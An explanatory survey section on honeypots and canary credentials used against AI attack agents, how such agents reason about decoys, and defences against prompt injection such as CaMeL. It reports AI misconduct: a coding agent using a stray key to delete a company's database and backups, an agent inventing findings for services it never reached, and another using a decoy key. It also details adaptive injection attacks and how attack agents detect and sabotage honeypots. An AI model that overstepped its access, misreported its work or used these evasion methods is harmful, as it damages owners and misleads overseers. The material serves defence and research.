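If each attempt has a chance $s$ of 10 percent of succeeding and the defender detects nothing, the agent always gets through eventually. If the defender catches 10 percent of failures, the agent's chance of getting through falls to 53 percent. Its chance of getting through five such barriers is about 4 percent.

An operator can still make up for this by sending many agents, so the defender has to use the first alarms to fix the weakness or block the whole group.

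The third study in *Optional Traps* tested how quickly a system could act on an alarm. It used no AI model. A test program on Google's cloud had a valid key to the records. When it tried to log in to OpenCanary, a real open-source honeypot, the records service refused its next request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login attempt. A separate legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests.

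The service also rejected forged and repeated alarms. An attacker who could forge an alarm might otherwise get real customers cut off.

The fourth study used teams of agents. In one run, three of five attacking agents used the canary key, and the service cut each of them off as soon as it did so, 39 to 59 seconds after giving out the key. The other two kept their access. No agent stole any records, but this is little evidence that the defence prevented theft, because all 90 attempts to export them used an address that didn't exist.

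### Legitimate agents that take the bait

Decoys can catch honest agents, although Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect "near-zero false positives" because honest users have no reason to touch a decoy. In another run in the fourth study, an honest agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page anyway, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access.

Three of the study's honest agents ran on a language model. One took the bait, one saw the canary key and left it alone, and one ran out of time. Three agents are far too few to estimate how often honest agents take the bait, and larger models may do better.

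But capable agents do use keys they come across. According to the security company GitGuardian, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working for the software company PocketOS in April 2026 when it had trouble with a password. The agent found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds.

Ordinary alarms have similar trouble. Sophos, another security company, found that coding agents set off a rule written more than five years ago to detect disguised commands, because the agents format harmless commands similarly. When a download fails, an agent may also try one tool after another, much as a human intruder would.

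Even a low rate of mistakes could change what an alarm means. Suppose a company has one intruder a month, with a 95 percent chance of touching a decoy, and its own agents carry out 10,000 tasks. If they touch a decoy in one task out of every thousand, the share of alarms that come from the intruder is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+10} \approx 9\%$$

If honest agents never touched decoys, the share would be 100 percent.

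An alarm set off by a company's own agent can still be useful. If the key in the PocketOS case had been a canary, it would have exposed the agent's misuse of credentials, and the agent could not have used it to delete anything. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend placing decoys outside the areas where a company's agents are allowed to work. Contact with a decoy then suggests that someone has hijacked or misconfigured an agent, or that the agent has strayed by itself.

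This is harder to reconcile with the other lesson of *Optional Traps*, that bait works best on the route an intruder has to take. An honest agent may have good reason to take the same route. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and keeping the response narrow and easy to reverse. His service cut off only the client that used the key, for 15 minutes.

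To cut off a single client, a service must be able to tell it apart from the others. If the service identifies clients by internet address, it may cut off everyone who shares that address. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving agents digital identities that other systems can verify, which would also help a company recognise when its own agent has set off an alarm.

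## How an agent can reason about a possibly false environment

An agent that suspects a decoy has to judge how likely the target is to be real, then decide whether to go ahead. An agent can do one of these well and the other badly. In a 2026 experiment, agents recognised 19 percent of honeypots unaided and 97 percent when given an explanation of the signs, but they still recommended attacking about a fifth of those they recognised. Going ahead despite suspicion isn't always a mistake, because if decoys are rare or touching one does little harm, an agent can lose more by avoiding everything suspicious than by sometimes touching a decoy.

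### What a reply can show

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a reply should change an agent's belief. Let $D$ mean that a machine is a decoy, $R$ that it is real, and $E$ the reply that the agent receives. After the reply, the odds that the machine is a decoy are

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid R)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(R)}$$

The last fraction is the odds before the reply. The middle one compares how often decoys and real machines give that reply. If a decoy answers exactly as a real machine would, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many such replies the agent gets.

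Suppose a tenth of the machines on a network are decoys, and the agent finds a warning sign on one machine. The sign appears on 90 percent of decoys and 30 percent of real machines. Because it is three times as common among decoys, the odds that this machine is a decoy rise from 1:9 to 3:9. That is a 25 percent chance, so the machine is still probably real.

An agent can also count the same evidence several times. If three files on a machine mention the same customer database, and each mention is twice as likely on a real machine as on a fake one, the agent might multiply the three ratios and get odds of 8:1 in favour of a real machine. But one person could easily have planted all three files, and then the second and third would add almost no evidence.

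Better evidence comes from a source that the opponent doesn't control, or from something that is hard or risky to fake. An agent that doubts a shop's claim about a safety certificate can check with the organisation that issues the certificates, rather than reread the shop's own pages. On a network, a defender can easily invent a file, but letting visitors affect other computers from a decoy is much riskier, so a careful defender prevents it.

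### When real machines pose as decoys

The middle fraction in Bayes' rule isn't fixed, because defenders choose how their machines look. Game theorists study this choice with signalling games, in which a sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message before acting. Here the defender knows which machines are honeypots, each machine's appearance is the message, and the attacker decides whether to attack.

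Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security*, model a game between an attacker and a defender who can disguise a honeypot as a normal computer or a normal computer as a honeypot. They look for equilibria, pairs of strategies that neither player can improve by changing alone. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, explain that the game has no equilibrium in which appearance fully reveals what a machine is. If appearance did reveal this, attackers would attack only the machines that looked real, and the defender would do better by making the real ones look like honeypots. In some equilibria every machine looks the same and the attacker learns nothing from appearance, while in others the attacker learns a little.

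Disguises use none of the defender's resources in that game. The same survey describes a later version by Çeker and colleagues in which disguises do use resources, which makes honest appearances possible under some conditions. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) includes a simple case of the same effect. If the attacker would react the same way to two appearances, a honeypot does better with the one that uses fewer resources. An agent should therefore give the most weight to features that take a lot of resources to imitate.

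Disguising real machines as decoys also works on some AI agents, as it did when Tracebit's fake security report labelled real targets as canaries.

### When to ignore a warning

Real decoys often show signs of being fake, so *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) gives the attacker an imperfect detector. In its honeypot example, a defender can make an idle honeypot look busy or a busy computer look idle. The detector raises an alarm for 90 percent of disguised machines and 30 percent of undisguised ones. Attacking a real machine is worth 15 points more to the attacker than leaving it alone, and leaving a honeypot alone is worth 22 points more than attacking it.

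| Share of machines that are honeypots | Defender's best strategy | Attacker's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9% | Make all machines look alike | Attack every machine |
| 9–19% | Make all machines look busy | Attack every machine, even after an alarm |
| 19–67% | Disguise some machines but not others | Usually heed the alarm |
| Over 67% | Make all machines look alike | Leave every machine alone |

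The second row follows from the earlier calculation. If 10 percent of the machines are honeypots, a busy machine that raises an alarm has a 25 percent chance of being one. The attacker expects to gain $0.75 \times 15 = 11.25$ points from a real machine and lose $0.25 \times 22 = 5.5$ points to a honeypot, so it should attack despite the alarm. An agent that notes a suspicion and then carries on may be doing the same calculation correctly.

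The payoffs are illustrative, and the example assumes both players know what share of the machines are honeypots. It also depends on a fairly weak alarm. An agent that calls a file an obvious honeypot presumably thinks the chance is much higher than 25 percent, and then the rarity of honeypots is no longer a good reason to attack. Attacking would make sense only if the agent expected a honeypot to do it very little harm.

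A better detector for the attacker can even help the defender, as Pawlick and Zhu found in *Deception by Design* (2015). In the later model, when honeypots are rare, an attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything, while an attacker with a good one uses it and attacks less often, which spares some real machines. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders shouldn't always try to remove every sign of a decoy, since a visible sign can put attackers off.

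### Planning for the worst plausible environment

An agent rarely knows what share of the machines on a network are decoys, so it can't tell which row of that table applies. It could instead plan for the worst environment it considers plausible. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002 report; 2005 journal article) shows how to do this for a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices.

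At each step $t$ of such a process, a decision maker in state $s$ picks an action $a$. Chance then determines the next state $s'$, and the decision maker receives a reward $r$. Ordinary planning uses a single estimate of the chances. Robust planning uses a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of plausible estimates and picks the action with the best worst case:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \mathbb{E}_p\big[\,r(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\,\big]$$

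$V_t(s)$ is the average total reward that the decision maker can count on from then on, whichever estimate in the set is true.

Iyengar measured how much reward this caution gives up in random problems where the decision maker either stops and takes a reward or accepts a loss to continue. An agent partway into a promising machine faces a similar choice. With a set wide enough to give 95 percent confidence, the robust plan earned about 15 percent less than the ordinary plan when the single estimate was right. In the worst case, it earned more than 2.5 times as much as the ordinary plan. Iyengar suggests that the two plans differed in only a few states, so an agent might get most of the protection by being careful only at critical points, such as before it runs an unfamiliar program.

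The three simulations were preliminary, and none involved deception. Deception is a problem for the method because Iyengar builds the set from past observations, and the set shrinks as the decision maker learns more. An agent inside a decoy gets its observations from the opponent, so collecting more could make it confidently wrong.

The other problem is that the plan allows for a new worst case at every step, whatever happened before. A real decoy has to stay consistent with its earlier replies, so the plan may guard against sequences of tricks that no decoy could carry out. Iyengar acknowledges that assuming the steps are independent isn't always appropriate.

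The agent also becomes useless if the set of environments it considers possible is too wide. If it can never rule out that a machine is a decoy, planning for the worst case means treating every machine as a decoy and attacking nothing. Something similar happened in the tests of CHeaT, where one warning made PentestGPT reject 99 percent of genuine text.

### A rule for choosing targets

An attacker with a limited budget can weigh its suspicions instead of assuming the worst. In September 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*. Their policy gives each machine, or host, a score:

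$$\text{score} = bV - (1-b)P$$

Here $b$ is how genuine the host looks, from 0 to 1. $V$ is the host's value, taken from a standard rating of how severe its known flaw is. $P$ is the loss from entering a decoy.

For example, take $P = 0.438$, the figure in the paper. A host with $b = 0.9$ and $V = 0.75$ scores

$$0.9\times0.75 - 0.1\times0.438 = 0.631$$

A host with a more severe flaw, $V = 0.98$, but a less convincing appearance, $b = 0.55$, scores

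$$0.55\times0.98 - 0.45\times0.438 = 0.342$$

The agent should try the first host before the second, even though a success on the second would be worth more.

The full policy also subtracts a term for what the agent has already spent on the host. The weight on this term starts at 10, so every ten cents of model use lowers the score by one point. The policy enters only hosts with positive scores, and the first host in the example would fall below zero after about six cents. The agent therefore gives up quickly on a host that becomes too expensive, whether or not it is a decoy.

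$P$ comes from an experiment in which an agent with a simple stopping rule spent an average of $0.438 on each honeypot it entered. $V$ isn't in dollars, so the scoring rule implicitly treats breaking into the most vulnerable possible host as worth one dollar. If Xie and colleagues had measured $P$ in cents, it would be 43.8, and both hosts in the example would have scores far below zero.

$P$ also leaves out most of the harm a decoy can do to an attacker. It covers wasted model use, but not an alarm that ends the whole attack or a trap that takes over the operator's machine. If $P$ were 4, the first host in the example would still score 0.275, but the second would score −1.26 and the agent should leave it alone.

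The other input, $b$, measures whether a host's replies look more like those of known honeypots or those of known real machines. Xie and colleagues say it isn't a true probability. Their formula caps it at about 0.88 even for a perfectly ordinary server, so the 0.9 in the example is slightly too high. An agent that treats $b$ as a probability may be too suspicious of some hosts and too trusting of others.

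Planning for the worst can reverse the decision this rule gives. Suppose the agent's best guess for a host with $V = 0.75$ is $b = 0.55$, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 0.8. The best guess gives a score of 0.215, so the host is worth trying. The worst case gives −0.082, so a robust planner would skip it. If most hosts are like this one, the robust planner will skip nearly the whole network.

### The 20-host test

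Xie and colleagues tested the policy on 12 deliberately vulnerable machines and eight honeypots. The attacker was the agent CAI running on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025.

The policy checks each host twice. Before the agent enters, a detector compares the host's replies with known examples and rejects the host only if two separate probes both indicate a honeypot. The detector rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the real machines. A simpler method that used only each host's greeting rejected three honeypots and one real machine, so the detector classified two more hosts correctly.

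After the agent breaks in, the policy checks whether the host behaves like a working computer and can affect a separate machine that the attacker controls. This check correctly identified all eight honeypots and all eight real machines. It cut the agent's average spending per honeypot from 50 cents to about 4 cents.

A defender can't easily fake this kind of evidence, but the perfect result came partly from the experiment's design. Xie and colleagues let the real machines reach the outside machine and blocked the honeypots from doing so. Many companies also block such connections from their real servers, so an agent relying on this check would wrongly abandon those servers.

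The detector also improved the order in which the agent tried hosts. Among the 16 hosts that passed the first check, the five with the most severe flaws included only three real machines on average, compared with 3.75 for five hosts picked at random. Honeypots are meant to look attractive, so an agent that picks the most attractive targets will meet more of them. Ranking by $b$ alone put 4.5 real machines in the top five, and ranking by the full score put 4.83 there.

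Xie and colleagues then compared the whole policy with picking hosts at random and with giving each host an equal share of the budget. They ran each method three times at each of five budgets. The table shows the total number of real machines the agent broke into over the three runs. The maximum is 12, because the agent could break into only four of the real machines in each run.

| Budget per run | Random choice | Equal shares | Full policy |
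|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| $3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| $4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| $5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The full policy did at least as well as the others at every budget, but the differences are small given only three runs. Avoiding honeypots also explains little of its lead. With a $5 budget, the agent spent an average of 18 cents per run on honeypots under the full policy, 20 cents with random choice and 23 cents with equal shares. Saving two to five cents probably wouldn't pay for the extra break-ins.

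Giving up on expensive hosts seems to have mattered more. When Xie and colleagues removed the term for past spending, the number of machines the agent broke into across three runs fell from 11 to one. Without that term, nothing lowered the score of a host that was using up the budget, so the agent kept working on too few hosts. Removing the detector that runs before entry reduced the total only to 10, although spending on honeypots rose to 61 cents per run. Removing the check after entry reduced the total to eight.

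The 20 hosts had already passed a scan for known flaws, which costs 0.2 to 0.3 cents per machine. In a larger network, scanning 1,000 machines without flaws would add $2 to $3. Xie and colleagues consider this negligible, but it is around half of the largest budget they tested.

### Rouxii and the signs of known honeypots

The detector in that test was ordinary software, and the language model only acted on its results. In *Rouxii*, also from September 2026, Cordeiro and colleagues had the model make the judgement itself. The probes are fixed programs, but the model chooses which to run, reads the results, and labels each service as a honeypot, real or absent.

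Cordeiro and colleagues compared two versions. The *uninformed* version saw only the raw results. The *informed* version also received labels marking known signs of honeypots in those results, and a rule for using them to classify a service. Everything else was the same.

The tests covered three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, from DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba, on eleven network layouts. The layouts combined a honeypot that imitates an ordinary server, a real server of the same kind, and two honeypots that imitate industrial equipment. Twelve rounds produced 1,544 reports, 792 from the two versions of Rouxii and the rest from two older agents, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy.

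| Honeypots correctly identified | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | 68% | 98% |
| Industrial equipment | 11% | 97% |
| All | 19% | 97% |

The result was consistent across rounds. The uninformed version never identified more than 23.8 percent of the honeypots in a round, and the informed version never identified fewer than 94 percent. But all 1,008 honeypot services that each version faced came from the same three programs, so the 97 percent only shows how well the clues work on those programs. Similar clues were much less useful against AgentSnare's fake computer, which differs on every visit.

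Most of the gain came from industrial equipment, which accounted for six in every seven honeypot services. The uninformed models recognised 38 percent of this equipment's fake web pages, but only 9 of the 648 services on its three specialised protocols. They may not have known how real equipment of this kind replies.

### Wrong verdicts and stalled runs

The two older agents seem to have done even worse than the uninformed Rouxii. PentestGPT correctly identified 11 percent of the honeypots, and HackingBuddy, which tested only ordinary servers, identified 16 percent. But PentestGPT's score combines cases where it examined a honeypot and wrongly called it real with cases where it stalled and never reached a verdict.

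| Outcome for 1,008 honeypot services | Uninformed Rouxii | PentestGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified | 189 | 106 |
| Examined but not identified | 819 | 276 |
| Stalled without a verdict | 0 | 511 |
| Invented a finding without making contact | 0 | 115 |

Every miss by the uninformed Rouxii was a wrong verdict. PentestGPT reached a verdict on only 382 services and was right about 28 percent of them. The services it examined may have been easier, so this result doesn't show that it judges services better than Rouxii.

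Cordeiro and colleagues count the stalls as a success for the honeypots. The stalls did slow the attacker, since PentestGPT averaged up to 149 minutes per layout with one model, compared with about five minutes for the uninformed Rouxii. But most happened on simulated industrial equipment, where PentestGPT often used general tools that don't support the equipment's protocols. Real equipment might have stalled it too. The test included no real equipment, so we can't tell how many stalls came from deception and how many from using the wrong tool.

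The 115 invented findings are more worrying for the agent's operator because they look like results, whereas a stalled agent leaves a visible gap in its report. After getting no useful reply, PentestGPT reported on services it had never managed to contact.

### Whether framing made the difference

Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that "framing, not evidence" limited the uninformed version, and their argument is reasonable. Both versions ran the same probes, and the known signs appeared in the results at almost exactly the same rate, over 99 percent, but the uninformed models didn't use them.

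However, the informed version's prompt contained much more than a new framing. In Bayes' rule, a new framing would raise the agent's starting odds by making it think of decoys. The labels and the rule instead gave the agent the middle fraction, how strongly each result points to a honeypot. Someone who can't read a medical scan would also improve greatly with a labelled scan and a rule for reading it, though their problem isn't framing.

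The uninformed version also had some of the framing, because it had to label every service as a honeypot, real or absent, which implied that honeypots were possible. Elsewhere in the paper, Cordeiro and colleagues describe the problem as "a knowledge gap", which fits the results better. The models did best on ordinary servers, which probably appeared most often in their training data, and almost always failed on obscure industrial protocols.

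A better experiment would add a version that only warns the agent to expect honeypots and another that labels the signs without giving the rule. It would also compare the model with a short program that applies the rule. If the program did as well as the model, the 97 percent result would mainly be evidence that the rule is good and that models can follow it.

### False alarms

An agent that calls every server a honeypot will identify every honeypot, so a detection score means little without the false alarm rate. On the real server, the informed version raised a false alarm in 1 of 142 cases and the uninformed version in 7 of 142. This is good evidence that the clues didn't make the models too suspicious of ordinary servers. PentestGPT and HackingBuddy each raised false alarms in about 19 percent of cases.

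But every industrial service in the test was a honeypot, so an agent that called all of them fake would have scored 100 percent. Two of the three informed models did that. They may have read the signs correctly, or they may have flagged anything industrial, and the results would look the same either way.

The missing figure matters a great deal in practice. *Rouxii* cites a count of roughly 150,000 industrial systems on the internet, in which about one in five apparent devices was a honeypot or otherwise abnormal. Suppose that one in five is a honeypot, that the agent flags 97 percent of honeypots, and that it wrongly flags a share $f$ of real devices. The chance that a flagged device really is a honeypot is

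$$\frac{0.2\times0.97}{0.2\times0.97 + 0.8f}$$

If $f$ is 0.7 percent, as on the ordinary server, the chance is 97 percent. If $f$ is 30 percent, the chance falls to 45 percent, so more than half of the devices that the agent avoids are real.

Defenders could also raise $f$ deliberately. In Rouxii's tests, the honeypots showed the known signs, and nobody had added those signs to the real server. Carroll and Grosu's defender would add some of them to real machines, if they were easy to copy and didn't disrupt normal use. An agent that followed the rule would then avoid the machines the defender wanted to protect.

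### Acting on a suspicion

Rouxii's results seem to conflict with Honeyquest's, in which models often named a trap and attacked one anyway. Rouxii's agents did this too, but less often. After the agents had labelled the services, Cordeiro and colleagues told them that the results included honeypots and asked for their next step. The uninformed version recommended attacking 27 percent of the services it had called honeypots, and the informed version 21 percent.

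The two sets of results are compatible because the clues changed what the agents believed but not how much they would lose by touching a decoy. Even an agent that is 97 percent sure a service is fake has reason to attack it if that loss is less than about 3 percent of the gain from attacking a real target.

The questions also differed. In Honeyquest a model could mark any number of lines, while Rouxii's agents had to name a next step and could choose to avoid a target. This may explain part of the gap between 21 percent and Honeyquest's 73 percent, although the models and material also differed.

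Rouxii's agents had another reason to attack a known honeypot, because sabotage can stop it from recording the attacker or make its records unreliable. When Rouxii offered its agents the chance to sabotage honeypots they had identified, the informed version accepted in 655 of 663 cases and the uninformed version in 140 of 195. The instructions at that stage told the agent that it needed to test the honeypots' security, so these figures may mostly reflect obedience. Even so, they show that attacking a recognised decoy isn't always a failure of judgement.

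The warning about honeypots made both versions more cautious. Of the services that each had planned to attack before the warning, the informed version switched to avoiding 40 percent and the uninformed version 23 percent. Cordeiro and colleagues interpret this as deception working as intended. However, their figures combine real services with honeypots, so they don't show how many of these changes were correct. Dropping a fake target saves an agent some effort, but the defender benefits if the target is real, much as the red-teamers in the Tularosa study made less progress when they merely suspected decoys.

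An operator can reduce the harm from either mistake. Each of these rules depends on how much harm a decoy can do to the agent, which depends partly on which passwords, files and permissions the operator has given it. When a decoy can do little harm, the agent can risk checking a suspicious target instead of avoiding it.

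## Agent designs that limit what a hostile environment can do

The harm a hostile page does depends on what the agent can do after reading it. A developer can make the model harder to fool by training it to ignore planted instructions or by filtering what it reads. Alternatively, the developer can assume that something will eventually fool the model and restrict what a fooled model can do.

Training and filtering stop most known attacks but often fail against attackers who adapt. Restricting what the agent can do holds up better. The best-known restrictive design, CaMeL, stopped every planted instruction in one 2026 test, but it halved the number of tasks the agent completed. The strictest designs make an agent decide its steps in advance, which is hardest for an agent that has to explore, and none of them corrects false data.

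### Training, prompting and filtering

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions so that it learns to keep to the user's task. Prompting defences change only the model's input, for example by repeating the user's task after any outside text. A filter is a separate model that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an attack.

All three look good in tests that use a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success near zero. Their automated attacker writes a text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and revises the text, over many rounds. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against five of the defences.

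| Defence | Method | Known attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | – | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

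The attacker in these tests had many tries and plenty of computing power, and could see a filter's confidence score when attacking it. The owner of a hostile page gets far less feedback from a passing agent. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. They also found that, in a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69 percent while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them, so a defence that survives an automated test may still be weak.

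### How well current models resist

Developers now publish some of these figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that attacks on its browser agent succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7 percent of attempts against the older Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9 percent against Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. But on coding and computer-use tests, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so resistance doesn't improve steadily on every measure.

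OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that injections typed directly into a chat had a low success rate, but that attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content, which is how a hostile environment reaches an agent. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 only against attacks it already knew, on one kind of connection to outside services.

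A low success rate per attempt can still be a problem if the attacker can try many times. At 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though. VentureBeat reports that when the older Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level after about eight. Attacks seem to succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence of safety in another.

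### Sandboxes and separate secrets

A sandbox works even when the model is completely fooled, which is why Strix could not leak its key in the AgentTrap tests by Wang and colleagues. After the ARTEX tests, David recommends giving each task a disposable sandbox, keeping secrets out of it, and restricting its network access.

The last recommendation is difficult for an attack agent to follow fully because it has to communicate with its target, which is also its opponent. An operator can block every other address, but the target can still request anything inside the sandbox, such as passwords the agent has collected from earlier machines. Using a fresh sandbox for each task limits how much data accumulates there.

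A sandbox also can't take away authority that the agent needs for its job. An agent that manages someone's email must be able to send email. If it works in a browser where the user is already logged in, an attacker can plant an instruction that gets the agent to use the account, without needing the password. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

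Rahul Dev T Y and Hiran V. (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, argue that protections built for chat systems may not be enough for penetration testing agents. One likely reason is that these agents normally run exploits and submit passwords to strangers' servers, so a guardrail can't treat those actions as signs of a hijacking.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to enforce the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

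| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads outside data | Change what goes into an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a simple answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
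| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside data without tools | Change the values the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before any outside data arrives | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request from the model's context after the model has acted on it | Influence that first action |

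Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. Under the second pattern, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can change what the email says, but it can't change who receives it or add a third step.

How much usefulness an agent loses depends on its job. For an agent that writes software, the safest design in the paper shows the main model only a strictly formatted description of the functions in outside code, in which names might be limited to 30 characters. The agent then works without the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Asking the user to approve each risky step is easier to build, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve unsafe actions. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models,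 and recommend building agents for particular applications instead.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns with a record of where every value came from. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate this kind of plan with a request to find Bob's email address in a team's chat messages and send him the time of a meeting:

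1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the note.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages. The planning model never sees them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to a second model, which has no tools and has to return an email address.
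4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record its sources and who may read it.
5. Before it sends the note, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

In the notation used earlier for an agent $A$ with goal $g$ in an environment altered by $M$, the planner writes a program $\pi$ from the goal alone, and only the program meets the environment:

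$$\pi = A(g), \qquad a_t = \pi\big(M(e_1),\dots,M(e_t)\big)$$

The opponent can choose what goes into the program $\pi$ but can't rewrite it. If a chat message tells the agent to forward everything to a stranger, the agent won't do it, because the program has no such step.

A message that gives a false address for Bob is harder to stop. The second model may return the false address, and the program will send the note there. A policy could refuse any address that came from an untrusted source, but Bob's real address also comes from the chat, so this policy would block the user's task too. The user would have to confirm the address, or the agent would need a trusted list of contacts.

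*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of agents that label data as trusted or untrusted, that changing untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted. The guarantee depends on correct labels, so it doesn't cover a hostile source that the operator has marked as trusted.

### Security and completed tasks

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, chat, travel and banking tasks with attacks planted in the tools' output. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 41.5 percent of the time against an undefended agent and never against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed 30.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.9 percent for the undefended agent.

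Hu and colleagues tested CaMeL as a rival to their own design, and gave its planner three attempts to produce a working program instead of ten. They say this lower limit explains why their result differs from the original paper's loss of roughly 35 percent, though that loss would still be large. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a fairly weak planner by late-2026 standards, and CaMeL depends heavily on its planner.

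*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a simpler version of the same split, in which one model planned and another read the page. Attacks that reworded the theft of a secret never succeeded against this design, because the model reading the page had no access to the secret. The same attacks succeeded in 32.5 percent of cases against a model trained with SecAlign, a method for resisting planted instructions.

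*The Attacker Moves Second* tested no design of this kind, and five of its 14 researchers had also worked on CaMeL. The omission matters less than it would for a filter, because an attacker can't make a program take a step it doesn't contain. An adaptive attacker would instead look for mistakes in the interpreter or policies, or for false values that make permitted steps harmful.

### Later versions of CaMeL

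Connecting agents in a team can undo the separation. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator's planner never saw it, but the coordinator's program included a summary of the data in its written request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

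Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a wider set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The average gain over ordinary CaMeL is small, but the applicant example shows that an attacker who knows about the gap can exploit it. The drop in completed tasks tended to be smaller for stronger models.

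CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it runs. Software maps the plan's possible steps and tests the map against rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If the plan could break a rule, the software shows the planner how, and the planner tries again. This avoids discovering the problem halfway through the plan, but the map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

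*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, a system for agents that use websites. Baya completed 77.8 percent of 581 ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7 percent for an undefended agent that could use the same list of website operations and 55.1 percent for one that used only a browser. In a separate security test, attacks succeeded 0 percent of the time against Baya, 16.2 percent against the agent with the list of operations and 25.5 percent against the browser-only agent. Baya was slower, taking about 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 and 60 for the other two.

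Baya could plan so well because the researchers had documented each website's operations by hand before the tests. An agent exploring an unfamiliar site has no such documentation. Baya is also designed for websites with honest operators, where only visitors, advertisers and other outsiders plant attacks. It therefore suits a shopping agent reading hostile reviews much better than an agent exploring an opponent's server.

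Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have to prepare for many more surprises. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for each expected situation, such as a cookie consent pop-up. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 62 in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 with a single attempt. The reported retention of up to 57 percent of performance therefore depends on someone being able to pick out the successful attempt.

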